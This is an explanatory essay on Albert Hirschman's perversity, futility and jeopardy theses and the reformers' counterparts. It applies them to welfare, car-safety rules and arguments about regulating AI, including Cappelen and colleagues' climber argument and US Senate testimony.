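# Hirschman's perversity, futility and jeopardy theses in debates over regulating technology and AI

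## Hirschman's three arguments against reform and their counterparts among reformers

Perversity, futility and jeopardy are the economist Albert O. Hirschman's names for three stock arguments against reform. The perversity thesis is that a measure will worsen the problem its supporters want to solve. The futility thesis is that it will leave the problem essentially unchanged. The jeopardy thesis is that the measure, even if good in itself, will endanger an earlier achievement or another value. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, Hirschman (1991) traced these arguments from the French Revolution to the welfare state and then, to his surprise, found matching arguments among reformers.

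Although Hirschman was not writing about technology, a proposal to regulate a new technology is a reform, and people on both sides of the debate over regulating artificial intelligence (AI) use the same stock arguments. Sorting an argument into one of these types does not refute it, since some reforms do backfire. The political theorist John Dunn made this point in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991). He granted that the three claims are easy to misapply, but added that they sometimes carry warnings of great practical urgency.

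### The welfare panel of 1985

Hirschman, who was from Berlin, left Germany in 1933. According to Jacobin's *To Beat the Right, We Have to Understand Their Arguments* (2021), he fought against Franco's side in the Spanish Civil War and later helped prominent anti-fascists escape the Nazis, then reached the United States and worked for its army. After the war he worked on Europe's reconstruction at the Federal Reserve Board, spent four years in Bogotá as an economic adviser, and taught at Yale, Columbia, Harvard and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

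The book grew out of a meeting of a panel on the troubles of the welfare state. The Ford Foundation, uneasy about neoconservative attacks on social programmes, had set up the panel in 1985 and made Hirschman a member. Another member, the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, opened the discussion by recalling a 1949 lecture by the English sociologist T. H. Marshall. Marshall had described citizenship in the West as growing in three stages, with civil rights such as free speech and equal justice in the eighteenth century, a wider right to vote in the nineteenth, and social rights, meaning a minimum of education, health and economic security, in the twentieth. Dahrendorf thought Marshall had been too optimistic about the social rights.

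Hirschman thought that Dahrendorf had not gone far enough. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that previewed the book, Hirschman (1988) argued that each of Marshall's stages had met a counterattack. Enemies of the French Revolution rejected the Declaration of the Rights of Man along with everything else the revolutionaries had done. As the vote spread, novelists, philosophers and psychologists poured contempt on the masses and on parliaments. He found the attack on the welfare state rather mild by comparison.

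Many American liberals of the 1980s wanted to know what sort of person becomes a conservative. Hirschman counted himself among them, but he expected the question to widen the gap between liberals and conservatives, so he studied the content and form of people's arguments instead. He came to believe that the demands of arguing shape what people say more than their characters or convictions do.

### A case of each

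Edmund Burke used the perversity thesis in 1790, when he predicted that the French Revolution, despite its talk of the rights of man, would end in "an ignoble oligarchy". He argued that people who pursue the public good can ruin everyone without meaning to. Hirschman saw this as an inversion of Adam Smith's argument that people who pursue their own gain can unintentionally enrich everyone.

The perversity thesis is easier to follow in arguments about welfare. Charles Murray argued in *Losing Ground* (1984) that American public assistance gave people on low wages a strong reason to stop working. They went on welfare and stayed there, he claimed, and the country ended up with more poor people than before. Hirschman found the same reasoning in attacks on the English Poor Laws a century and a half earlier. Parliament acted on it in 1834 with a law that made the workhouse the only form of relief.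 Workhouses separated families and put inmates in special clothing to deter anyone who might prefer relief to work. Dickens attacked the system in *Oliver Twist*, and Disraeli said it made poverty a crime. Hirschman thought the experience was bad enough to discredit the perversity thesis about welfare for a long time afterwards.

The standard example of the futility thesis comes from the Italian social scientists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto. As Italy moved towards universal suffrage, they argued that a minority rules in every society and that the vote would not change this. Pareto thought even a socialist revolution would only replace one elite with another. A review of Hirschman's book in the conservative magazine Chronicles overstates their argument when it says they claimed the vote would strengthen the old upper classes' hold on power. That would be a perversity argument, because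 the reform would make things worse rather than leave them unchanged.

The best example of the jeopardy thesis is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Hayek accepted much of what welfare states do, including public parks, provision for the disabled, and a minimum of sustenance that could rise as a country grew richer. He objected to the method. He argued that if only the government may provide pensions or medical care, and it promises each person a particular result, then its officials need wide discretion over individuals, who have no other provider to turn to. A legislature that only sets the goal cannot protect them from the agency that carries it out. On this argument, the services may work as their supporters hope but still damage personal liberty, an older achievement.

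Hirschman's own summary of Hayek comes from an earlier book, *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). In Hirschman's version the argument has four steps:

1. People can agree on only a few common tasks.
2. A democratic government has to rest on agreement.
3. So government stays democratic only while it keeps to those few tasks.
4. A state that takes on more can do so only by coercion, which destroys both liberty and democracy.

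Hirschman read Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) as an argument against any expansion of government. The historian of economics Bruce Caldwell disagrees. In *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State* (2010), he argues that Hayek was attacking central planning under state ownership, and did not make his case against the welfare state until 1960, when he warned of slow and unintended drift. The distinction affects how to test the claim. Western Europe's welfare states kept their political freedoms, which is strong evidence against a prediction of swift tyranny but much weaker evidence against a prediction of gradual loss.

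### One rule, several outcomes

To see how the arguments differ, suppose a town has 100 road accidents a year and the council orders every driver to fit a speed limiter that also reports the car's position to the police.

- If the town then has 120 accidents, because drivers trust the device and stop watching the road, the rule is perverse.
- If it has 100, because the trouble was ice all along and not speed, the rule is futile.
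- If it has 60, but the police can now follow anyone anywhere, the rule works and people have lost a liberty. That is jeopardy.

The labels assume that the town would have stayed at 100 accidents without the rule. If growing traffic would have raised the number to 150, then 120 is a success, but someone who only compares the two years will call it a backfire.

Counting is less useful for assessing the jeopardy thesis, because forty fewer accidents and a loss of privacy have no common unit. Hirschman thought that such comparisons usually convince fewer people than a flat claim that a reform fails or backfires. The jeopardy thesis is more persuasive when a reform threatens an earlier one, because the critic can then ask whether it makes sense to give up old progress for new.

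None of the three labels fits a measure that works, but less well than expected. Suppose engineers expect the limiter to reduce accidents to 60, but drivers take slightly more risks because it protects them, and the figure is 75. This is called risk compensation. Hirschman thought such results far more typical than perversity. He granted that compulsory seat belts might make some drivers careless and so cause some accidents, but he thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise. He added that some measures hardly change behavior, since people are unlikely to blind themselves to collect a disability benefit. And where governments make policy in small, repeated steps, they have a good chance of noticing a backfire and correcting it.

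These are reasons to expect perversity to be uncommon, but the lecture does not count how often reforms have backfired. Hirschman had checked one case himself. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform, Law 200, that aimed to turn tenants into owners. Both conservatives and radicals repeated that it had backfired because landowners responded by evicting their tenants. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that the law had accomplished a variety of useful things and that its critics had defamed it.

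### Why perversity and futility turn up together

The town cannot have both 120 and 100 accidents in the same year. The two predictions rest on opposed views of society. Someone who predicts perversity thinks that people respond strongly to a rule, while someone who predicts futility thinks that the rule barely affects them. The welfare debate contains the same conflict. Murray claimed that aid corrupted the decisions of the poor, which could happen only if the aid reached them. Other critics of the welfare state said that the money went to administrators and social workers instead.

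Hirschman expected different people to make the perversity and futility arguments, which partly explains why one debate so often contains both. A measure's opponents are a coalition, and they don't have to agree with one another. The reviewer in Chronicles doubted that the two arguments conflict in practice, since administrators could absorb part of the money while the rest did harm. That seems right, but each thesis is then true of only part of the programme. One person can also sincerely hold both views. A critic who expects between 100 and 120 accidents is making one coherent forecast, that the rule will do no good and may do harm.

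### Why opponents accept the goal

None of these critics defended accidents, poverty or tyranny. Hirschman argued that public opinion in the modern West mostly favours progress, so anyone who attacks the aim of a popular reform starts at a disadvantage. Critics therefore find it easier to endorse the aim, "sincerely or otherwise", and then attack the reform's effects. He saw the same climate of opinion in the history of the word "reaction". The word passed from Newton's third law of motion into talk about society as a neutral term, then became an insult during the French Revolution, when even many of the Revolution's critics still believed that history moves forward.

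The words "sincerely or otherwise" matter because a saboteur and a supporter who has spotted a flaw will both accept the goal and dispute the means. Readers can't tell them apart by the form of their argument.

Hirschman also said that any group out of power, left or right, tends to use these arguments against whatever the people in power propose. When conservatives govern, liberals call conservative programmes perverse or futile. He did think the arguments were most typical of conservative attacks on progressive policies, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) repeats this qualification in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*. Sunstein's example from the left is the claim that more money for social programmes will do little or nothing about structural poverty. An older example is Lenin's dismissal of liberal democracy as a dictatorship of exploiters, although right-wing thinkers had called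 democratic institutions a fraud before him, as Femia notes in a discussion of Pareto.

### The reformers' versions

Hirschman had not planned a chapter on reformers. He added one because he kept noticing similarities between their arguments and the ones he was criticising. In 1993 he wrote an essay advising reformers for The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, in which he paired each progressive argument with the objection it answers.

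Reformers who use the imminent-danger thesis claim that disaster will follow unless the government adopts their measure at once. This answers the perversity thesis, because side effects hardly seem to matter if catastrophe is coming anyway. Reformers who claim that history is on their side argue that an outcome is inevitable, so resisting it is pointless. This mirrors the futility thesis, since both sides appeal to iron laws, which sceptics say prevent change and reformers say guarantee it. Reformers under the synergy illusion assume that good aims always support each other, so their measure has no real drawback. They answer the jeopardy thesis, that a new measure will wreck an old achievement, by saying that the measure will strengthen it.

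Applied to the speed limiter, the pairs look like this:

| Against the rule | For the rule |
|---|---|
| Perversity: drivers will trust the device and crash more often. | Imminent danger: deaths are about to soar, so fit the device now and worry about side effects later. |
| Futility: people will crash just as often as before. | History on our side: every car will have one within ten years, so there is no point in objecting. |
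| Jeopardy: the police will be able to follow everyone. | Synergy: safety and privacy go together, so nobody gives anything up. |

The pairing is a little loose. The contents page of *The Rhetoric of Reaction* groups imminent danger with the synergy illusion and lists counterparts of perversity separately. The Chronicles reviewer read imminent danger as the counterpart of jeopardy, which is also reasonable, since both arguments concern what people may lose, whether by acting (jeopardy) or by waiting (imminent danger).

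Hirschman thought imminent danger was the easiest of the three arguments for reformers to give up. Since 1917, he wrote, Western progressives had often presented redistribution at home, and later aid to poor countries, as necessary to avoid revolution. He called this a kind of blackmail and thought it had become stale even before the Soviet collapse made it largely unusable. Following the economist Gunnar Myrdal, he told reformers to argue that their policies are right and just.

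His reason supports only part of his advice. The end of Soviet communism removed one disaster from the argument, but it has no bearing on warnings about a flood or an epidemic, where the danger is the whole case for acting. Some warnings are also correct. The Chronicles reviewer mentions Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform on the Chinese mainland and ended up in exile on Taiwan.

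Hirschman also expected reformers to have little trouble dropping the claim that history was on their side, because recent events had gone against the people who used to make it. The synergy illusion was harder to give up, because reforms do sometimes support each other, and he did not ask reformers to keep quiet when they do. He worried about talk of a "false choice", as when someone calls the choice between environmental protection and economic growth a false one. A reformer who believes this will not look for the conflict, and will be badly prepared when an opponent finds it. Worse, people who are sure that nothing stands in the way of a reform can come to feel that nothing *should*, and they may then attack whatever does. If they sacrifice an older achievement to get the reform through, they prove the jeopardy thesis right. Hirschman advised reformers to admit from the outset that two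 aims, such as growth and equality, conflict, and then to look for the mix of policies that does the least damage to either.

He also thought that reformers could search too hard for possible problems. Wisconsin had begun to take child support directly from the wages of absent parents, and when others proposed extending the practice by federal law, participants in the discussion received a memorandum listing what might go wrong. Fathers might insist on abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought such possibilities worth considering in advance. But being able to imagine an evasion is very little evidence of how many people will try it, and a reformer hunting for every conceivable side effect may be slow to notice the real ones as they emerge. He recommended the economist's rule of stopping the search when continuing it would take more effort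 than it is worth.

### Two rules for a better argument

In the 1991 book Hirschman offered two rules for what he called a mature position. The first is that action and inaction both carry dangers, and people should look for both, assess them, and guard against them as far as they can. In the town with the speed limiters, the council should then give voters an estimate of the privacy they would lose with the limiters, and its opponents should estimate the accidents that would continue without them. The second rule is that nobody can know the harm of either course for certain, however confident the people who warn of it may be. Hirschman cited a French proverb for this, *le pire n'est pas toujours sûr*, which means that the worst outcome is not certain to happen.

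## What critics say the classification can and cannot show

Near the end of his 1991 book, Hirschman wrote that by showing how often the same reasoning recurs, he meant to establish "some presumption" that it is "frequently faulty". But an argument may also recur because it is often true.

Sunstein quotes Hirschman's observation that people use the three arguments almost routinely, in situations that have little in common, and more often than the facts justify. Hirschman concluded that something besides truth must make the arguments attractive. For perversity he suspected vanity, since a critic who says a reform will backfire looks more perceptive than everyone else.

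Hirschman's opponents deny that the right's earlier alarms were false. The reviewer in Chronicles suggested that they had perhaps only seemed false to Hirschman, and thought the left had usually proved as bad as the right predicted. Neither Hirschman nor the reviewer counted how many of the predictions came true.

David Gordon, a libertarian reviewer, gave a more mundane explanation for why the three arguments recur. In *Tea for One* (Mises Review, 1996), he argued that someone who accepts a reform's aim can hardly oppose it except by saying that it won't achieve that aim. This is not quite right about jeopardy, where the measure may achieve its aim, but the point holds if we add "or that it will do too much harm elsewhere." Almost any objection, good or bad, then falls under one of Hirschman's headings, so it is no surprise to find the same three everywhere.

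Suppose, as an invented example, that governments adopt 100 reforms and 10 of them backfire. If critics predict a backfire every time, a listener learns nothing from the warning, because the chance is 10 percent with or without it. If they warn about only 20 reforms, and 8 of those backfire, then a reform they warn about has a 40 percent chance of backfiring. So Hirschman was right that routine use makes a warning less informative. But a listener who ignores a routine warning should still put the chance at 10 percent, because the warning's being routine is not evidence in the reform's favour. Whether to presume that a reform won't backfire depends on how often reforms do, which a history of arguments cannot show.

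Researchers have a rough idea of how often perversity occurs for one kind of policy, the nudge. A nudge is a measure, such as a reminder, warning label or default setting, that steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise. Sunstein's survey of the research includes nudges with massive, modest and no measurable effects, and a few that made the problem worse. He concludes that true perversity is rare. However, Sunstein has a stake in this because he co-wrote *Nudge*, and the result may not carry over to taxes and bans because nudges are mild measures.

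Dunn added that people who are suspicious of overused arguments may have to apply that suspicion to their own beliefs. If repetition discredits conservatives' warnings, it equally discredits reformers' warnings of imminent danger.

In "The Rhetoric of Reaction: Two Years Later" (1993), Hirschman conceded his critics' main point, that finding one of his typical arguments in an attack on a reform "by no means constitutes in and of itself a refutation". He credited them with noticing this. Gordon, who quotes the passage, was amazed that a scholar of Hirschman's eminence had needed critics to point it out.

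In the title of his 1991 review in The Public Interest, Jerry Muller accused Hirschman of a "rhetoric of recrimination". The French sociologist Raymond Boudon asked in the title of a 1992 article in Le Débat whether rhetoric is reactionary. Hirschman replied in the magazine, treating the intransigent argument as an *idée reçue*, a commonplace that people repeat without examining it. He reused part of this reply in his 1993 essay.

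Boudon had a professional interest in perverse effects. According to Favre's *Nécessaire mais non suffisante* (1980), he had proposed making them one of the main tools of sociology. He meant effects that nobody intended or foresaw and that arise when many individuals each act for their own reasons. For example, thousands of drivers might leave early to avoid the rush and so create a new one. Hirschman's perversity thesis is much narrower, because it requires a measure and a result opposite to the measure's aim. A sociologist can therefore study perverse effects in Boudon's sense without opposing any reform.

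### One argument under three labels

Even for sorting arguments, the scheme can be hard to apply. Burke is Hirschman's leading example of perversity, but Dunn thinks Hirschman misclassified him. On Dunn's reading, Burke mainly argued that rebuilding the whole state on democratic lines, as the revolutionaries set out to do in 1789, would destroy existing civil rights and much else. That is a jeopardy argument against political democracy, rather than a perversity argument that granting the French civil rights would produce tyranny.

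Gordon rejects both readings. He says Burke believed that the revolutionaries had achieved their goals, and that the goals themselves were destructive. Gordon's evidence is that Burke's book appeared in 1790, too early to judge how the Revolution turned out. But the date shows only that Burke was making a prediction, as people who use the perversity thesis usually are.

The choice of label changes what counts as evidence. A historian testing the perversity reading would ask whether the new rights led to oppression, while one testing Dunn's reading would ask which liberties French people had before 1789 and whether remaking the state took those away. Dunn thinks Burke happened to be right in the short term. He also thinks jeopardy arguments apply more widely and more forcefully in modern politics than perversity arguments, so he wants people to measure them accurately.

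Burke's argument is hard to classify because it is unclear what he meant. Some arguments are hard to classify even when their meaning is clear. The blog post *Jeopardy, Perversity, Futility* (God of the Machine, 2006) discusses one about guns in the home. In its hypothetical case, a law removes the guns, and each year 20 fewer householders shoot themselves by accident, but emboldened robbers shoot 20 more.

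- If the law's supporters wanted to reduce crime, the law is perverse.
- If they wanted to reduce gun accidents, it worked, but at the cost of safety from robbers. That is jeopardy.
- If they wanted to protect innocent householders, the two changes cancel out and the law is futile.

The facts are the same in all three cases, and so is the critic's argument. Only the reformer's goal has changed.

Sunstein also argues that the line between jeopardy and perversity depends on how broadly people describe a goal. A measure might get people to eat less but leave them sadder. People who describe the goal as cutting calories will say the measure worked but endangered something else (jeopardy), while those who describe it as improving wellbeing will say it backfired (perversity). If the goal is described abstractly enough, any serious harm defeats it, so every case of jeopardy becomes one of perversity.

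A critic can describe a policy's goal so broadly that any drawback counts as a backfire, while a supporter can describe it so narrowly that none does. The best protection against such manipulation is to report the separate effects, in this example 20 fewer accidents and 20 more shootings by robbers, before anyone argues over the label.

### Reactionaries, emotion and sincerity

The political theorist Richard Shorten (2015) challenges the word "reaction" in Hirschman's title. In *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, he argues that the three arguments are conservative rather than reactionary. Conservatives treat change as risky and warn about its consequences. Reactionaries, in his account, care more about where history has gone wrong, and they may want drastic action to put it right. He associates their rhetoric with appeals to indignation, decadence and conspiracy. Interwar fascists, for instance,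 hardly appear in Hirschman's account of the attack on democracy, and their preference for action fits badly with the futility thesis.

If Shorten is right, Hirschman needed a different title, but Shorten keeps the three types as a description of conservative argument. That description may be too narrow, because people also use these arguments to call for more regulation. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, whom Sunstein discusses, argue that some nudges are futile or perverse and conclude that governments should use mandates instead.

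Shorten's more basic objection is to Hirschman's method. Classical writers on rhetoric distinguished three means of persuasion: reasoning (*logos*), emotion (*pathos*) and the speaker's character (*ethos*). Hirschman studied only the first, and only arguments about unintended consequences. Shorten rereads Burke to show how much this leaves out. Burke dwelt on blood and mutilated bodies, and on the suffering of Marie-Antoinette. He thought ten thousand swords should have leapt from their scabbards for her. Whether or not readers believed his predictions, those who shared his pity for the queen would also share his indignation at the people who had brought her down.

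The same thing happens in a dispute about speed limiters. A widow whose husband died in a crash and a police officer with thirty years on the roads may persuade the council when a table of accident figures does not. The officer's experience may be evidence of whether limiters work, and the widow's grief is not, but an explanation of why one side won the vote has to include both.

Shorten also thinks Hirschman portrayed his opponents as too calculating. In Hirschman's account, they typically begin with futility, then move to perversity or jeopardy once the reform plainly has effects. Shorten replies that people use rhetoric to persuade themselves as well as others, so a speaker who shifts arguments may believe each in turn. Sunstein similarly suggests that many people enjoy thinking a reform will fail, find it upsetting to think it will succeed, and believe what they would like to be true.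 Neither explanation helps determine whether the reform will fail.

Gordon noticed that the classification also leaves out objections that a measure is wrong whatever its results. A driver may believe that the state should not track innocent people, even if tracking them would save a hundred lives. Classifying this objection as jeopardy turns a principle into a loss to weigh against the lives saved, and the driver would reject that interpretation.

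### Sunstein's remedy

Sunstein proposes that people test claims about results instead of trading predictions. His survey includes a good example of a perversity claim, from Bubb and Pildes, who argue that American employers who automatically enrol workers in pension plans have often reduced total saving. They describe a specific mechanism in which more workers join, but the default contribution is only 3 percent of pay, and people tend to leave defaults alone.

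Suppose 100 workers earn the same salary. If they choose whether to join, 60 do so and contribute 8 percent, for a total of 4.8 salaries a year. If the employer enrols all 100 at 3 percent and nobody changes the setting, the total falls to 3. These numbers are invented, but an employer could replace them with real ones from its payroll. If the low default is the problem, a higher one might fix it. Sunstein usually responds to a failed nudge by proposing a better one, while Bubb and Pildes prefer a mandate.

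Futility claims need a different kind of care because people who call a measure futile usually mean that its effect is small relative to the problem, not that it has none. Sunstein asks readers to imagine an anti-smoking measure that prevents 1,000 early deaths a year in the United States, where smoking causes about 480,000. The measure would prevent only about 0.2 percent of those deaths, but if each death prevented is worth $10 million, it would be worth $10 billion a year.

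The $10 million is what economists call the value of a statistical life, and it is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The sensible comparison is then between the $10 billion and the cost of the measure, and the 480,000 is irrelevant to it. At $1 billion the measure is a bargain, but at $20 billion governments could do better by spending the money elsewhere.

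Dunn found a related weakness in the futility thesis as a conservative argument. The claim that an action will change nothing is discouraging, but it is a much weaker reason to hold back than the claim that the action will do harm. To argue against a measure on grounds of futility, a critic also has to show what would be lost by adopting it.

Sunstein adds to Hirschman's list the argument from distraction, which holds that a modest measure or concern draws attention away from a more important one. He does so after reading the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argue that policies to change individual behaviour have mostly had disappointing results and have reduced support for changes to the wider system. They suspect that corporations back policies aimed at individuals because those policies weaken support for systemic change.

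Sunstein thinks the evidence that nudges distract from stronger measures is very weak. Researchers have found in a survey that offering people a nudge can reduce their support for a carbon tax, but he doubts that any country has gone without such a tax because a nudge was available. Companies do not reliably favour nudges, and American ones have fought graphic warnings on tobacco. Many people who pushed for the large American climate law of 2022 also favoured climate nudges. A modest measure might even prepare the way for a drastic one, which is the opposite of distracting from it. Opponents of gun control fear this when they call a small restriction the first step to confiscation.

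Nobody can settle that question by experiment, because nobody can observe the same country's history both with and without the nudge. Sunstein is right that Chater and Loewenstein have not proved their case, but his doubts do not show that they are wrong.

Testing is also limited because Sunstein's final measure is welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, which works better for questions about pensions and smoking than for questions about liberty. Someone who thinks liberty matters apart from its effect on wellbeing can accept every number in a study and still reject the conclusion.

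### Do seat belts make drivers reckless?

Car safety is the oldest test of these ideas in technology regulation. In 1966 the US Congress authorised federal safety standards for cars, and manufacturers soon had to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be about 20 percent higher without these devices. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that buyers would have wanted some of the extra safety anyway, and that drivers responded to the devices by taking more risks, an effect called risk compensation. He concluded that these effects together cancelled virtually the whole gain.

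Sunstein points out that Peltzman found safety rules to be futile, not perverse, although people often cite him for the claim that they kill. If 120 people would have died without the rules, the engineers expected 100 deaths with them, while Peltzman estimated about 120. The rules would have been perverse only if deaths had risen above 120.

His figures over time also suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars while more pedestrians died. As with the guns, the label then depends on the goal. The rules were futile if the goal was to reduce total road deaths, but they worked if it was to protect people in cars, though they did so in a way that harmed pedestrians.

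Peltzman's result depends on his forecast, based on the years before the standards, of how many people would have died without them. Later researchers had a better comparison, because American states began passing seat belt laws at different times from the mid-1980s. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied the changes in belt use that these laws brought about. Simply comparing places with high and low belt use could make belts look useless, since people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous.

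They found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, and found no significant support for risk compensation. If belts had made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, since a driver's belt doesn't protect them. But belts saved far fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had estimated. Risk compensation might explain this gap, but so might other factors. For example, the most reckless drivers may be the last to wear belts.

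This is good evidence against calling seat-belt laws futile or perverse. It is weaker evidence against Peltzman, who studied the equipment that manufacturers had to install in the 1960s, not laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Some drivers may still compensate by driving slightly less carefully, but too slightly for this kind of study to detect.

### Questions for a tester

A reader can ask five questions about the claim that a seat-belt law will cause deaths, or about any other claim that a measure will backfire, fail or do damage elsewhere.

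1. **Which goal?** The law might aim to protect people in cars or everyone on the road.
2. **Compared with what?** The right comparison is with the deaths there would have been without the law.
3. **By what mechanism?** Belted drivers would have to drive faster or pay less attention, and that should show up in deaths among pedestrians.
4. **How large?** Extra recklessness could cancel a tenth of the lives saved, all of them, or more than all, and only the last of these is perversity.
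5. **On what evidence?** Death rates from states that passed the law at different times are worth far more than a story about one careless driver.

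## Arguments that AI regulation will backfire, fail or cost too much

No scholar seems to have applied Hirschman's scheme to AI by name, and opponents of AI regulation don't use his labels. Calling one of their arguments a perversity or futility argument is therefore an interpretation, and several of the arguments fit more than one label.

### Rules that move or misdirect the danger

The forum essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes its case through four short stories.

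- A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to fix its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos instead, because an outdated law makes approval depend on that.
- Officials refuse computing time to a small group that wants to study how models work inside, while defence contractors with old government ties get theirs.
- The United States shuts down its AI companies after a frightening film. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, China carries on, and within four years the technology is back where it was, but in countries that care less about safety.
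- A licensing law forbids powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three companies end up making more than half of everything America manufactures.

The author calls these archetypes rather than forecasts, but expects more than one of them to appear if heavy regulation passes. The supporting evidence is slight, mainly a mention of research ethics boards and a claim that American environmental law, as enforced, speeds up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones. These are fair examples of rules failing to serve their purpose, but we can't infer from them how often this happens. The first story also assumes that the company has a fixed number of safety staff. If the law made it hire two more people to handle the paperwork, the researcher could continue her project.

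In the third story, AI development moves to places or developers that a rule does not reach. Suppose a country bans all ten of its AI projects, each of which has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a serious accident, and that this chance doubles for any project that moves abroad. If three move and seven close, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.10 a year to 0.06, but if six move and four close, it rises to 0.12. With these invented numbers, the ban backfires only if more than half the projects move. If fewer than half move, the ban still reduces accidents, but by less than if they had all closed.

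How many would move depends on which country acts. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a European ban might not affect the rules in America or China. Countries without a ban could also expect faster growth, so they would have a strong reason to stay out of any agreement. Supporters of regulation can answer that this is a reason to bring more countries in, but it is still a serious problem for any government acting alone.

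A rule could also backfire even if nobody relocates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, assigns a hazard to the irreversible loss of human control, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of losing control in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. If a rule slows development so that the same gains in capability take two years and the hazard stays at 0.01, the total is 0.24 and the probability is about 21 percent.

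But the extra year also gives safety researchers time to learn how to align and test models. If their work brings the average hazard below 0.005 a month, the slowdown reduces the risk. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units, as the paper acknowledges. The faster country has the lower risk only if the danger ends once the gains are made. Otherwise it spends the second year with a more capable and more hazardous AI, and its two-year risk is at least as high as the slower country's.

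### The doomed rock climber

In the philosophy paper *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a more general perversity argument. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

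Cappelen and colleagues think AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. **Certain Failure.** AI will have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting Worse.** The expected outcome is worse if AI is more powerful when it first fails.
3. **Comparison.** Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to reach before that first failure.
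4. **Common Decency.** People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failure would kill 10,000 people in year 1, 20,000 in year 2, 40,000 in year 3 and 80,000 in year 4. Without safeguards, the first failure is equally likely in year 1 or year 2, so the expected number of deaths is 15,000. With safeguards, it is equally likely in year 3 or year 4, so it comes two years later on average, but the expected number of deaths is 60,000, four times as many.

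The paper calls critics who reject Certain Failure "optimists." In the example, safeguards are worthwhile if they have more than a 75 percent chance of preventing failure altogether, since a 25 percent chance of 60,000 deaths amounts to 15,000 expected deaths. "Mitigators" reject Getting Worse because they expect to limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would for the climber. They would need to prevent more than three-quarters of the deaths.

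Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet such targets for long, because safety depends on fallible people and devices and requires a precision that doing damage does not. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. The argument is strongest if the possible damage keeps growing. If the safeguards hold until year 8, when a failure would kill 1.28 million people, they need an almost 99 percent chance of preventing one for good.

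Holists want to count everything that happens, not only the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack bigger, but one should obviously save it. The paper lists holists as rejecting Comparison, but in this example Comparison is true and Getting Worse is false, because the outcome is better overall even though the first disaster is bigger. The same can happen with AI. If AI failed every year without safeguards, 150,000 people would die over the four years in the AI example, compared with 80,000 if safeguards prevented all but the last failure.

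The most damaging objection seems to be that an AI accident, unlike a fall that ends a climb, ends AI development only if people react by stopping. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that a small disaster might prompt precautions against a larger one, and that an AI that seems safe may attract money and so bring the final catastrophe sooner. Both are possible, but they are claims about how governments and investors behave, and the paper offers no evidence for them. Cappelen and colleagues do want campaigners to use accidents to win a ban, though they stress that they don't support causing any.

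On an online forum, one reader asked whether Cappelen and colleagues' argument assumed its conclusion. Another objected that the main safety measure people are calling for is a halt. A halt would keep the climber at four feet, so Comparison is false for it. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. Their argument therefore counts against safeguards that let development continue, and could support much stricter regulation.

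### The genie and the bottle

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from a US Senate subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and found that witnesses from industry often treated AI as inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He said that AI algorithms are public and that anyone can send the software around the world instantly.

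Leach argues that senators picked up such beliefs from the industry and dropped the qualifications. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that current systems could not yet help to cure cancer. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". But the study cannot show who influenced whom. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, before Dally spoke at the third.

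Blumenthal also said he did not expect a pause in AI development, and compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules. Leach reads this as a belief that legislation cannot meaningfully shape AI, but it could equally be a complaint about the lack of rules.

Leach also notices that the industry describes AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that regulation might stunt it. Both claims can be true if AI is certain to be developed somewhere but any one country could lose its share. In that case, the industry is making two objections, that regulation can't stop AI and that it may end America's lead, and they need different evidence.

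The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* replies that talk of inevitability makes AI's present course look like the only one possible, when people can still contest it. But the historical precedents are limited. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers from pumping their own petrol, under a law they trace to worries about automation.

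Dally was right at least that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It is harder to predict how soon everyone will have access to the abilities of the most advanced closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers.

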